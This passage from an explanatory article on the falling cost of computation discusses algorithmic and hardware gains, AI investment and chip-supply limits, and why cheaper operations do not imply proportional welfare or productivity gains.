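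Better algorithms could shorten that wait. If they continued to save a factor of 2.1 a year, they and cheaper hardware would together give an almost threefold gain each year, and a thousandfold gain would take between six and seven years. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress may slow if computation stops growing, because the largest gains came from using the same few inventions at ever larger scales. The bleakest of the three scenarios therefore depends on how much algorithms rely on scale.

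So far, spending has not stalled. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI says AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year and argues that increasing it much faster would require dramatic economic changes. These figures can't yet distinguish a final push to transformative AI from growth that revenue can sustain.

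A limited supply of chips may force a slowdown before a lack of money does. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the training compute of the leading models. A single training run can't take up a rapidly growing share of the world's chips for long.

### What a cheaper operation is worth

These ratios don't measure how much better off people are, so a trillion-fold fall in the cost of an operation doesn't imply a trillion-fold gain in welfare. Nordhaus had almost no information on how people divided their computing among tasks or what each task was worth to them, and his index leaves out software, networks and other things that make computers useful.

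On MIT FutureTech's assumptions, for example, ENIAC's nine years of operations cost about $12 million in 2026 dollars. An H100 could do the same operations for far less than a cent. If operations became another thousand times cheaper, the extra saving on that work would also be far less than a cent.

The rest of the benefit comes from operations that nobody would have bought at the old price. At ENIAC's cost per operation, one hour of computation on an H100 would cost $123 trillion, nearly a year of the world's output. In 2026 people rented an H100 for a few dollars an hour, and many used it for tasks that would not have been worth doing at a much higher price.

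Cheap computation is also worth little without people and organizations that can use it. A company that spends 5% of its budget on computing saves at most 5% if computing becomes free, unless it finds new uses for it. Coyle and Hampton studied the cost of computation partly to see whether it could explain the slowdown in productivity growth. Computation had kept getting cheaper, so they concluded that any technological cause more likely lay elsewhere, such as in workers' skills or how companies organize work.
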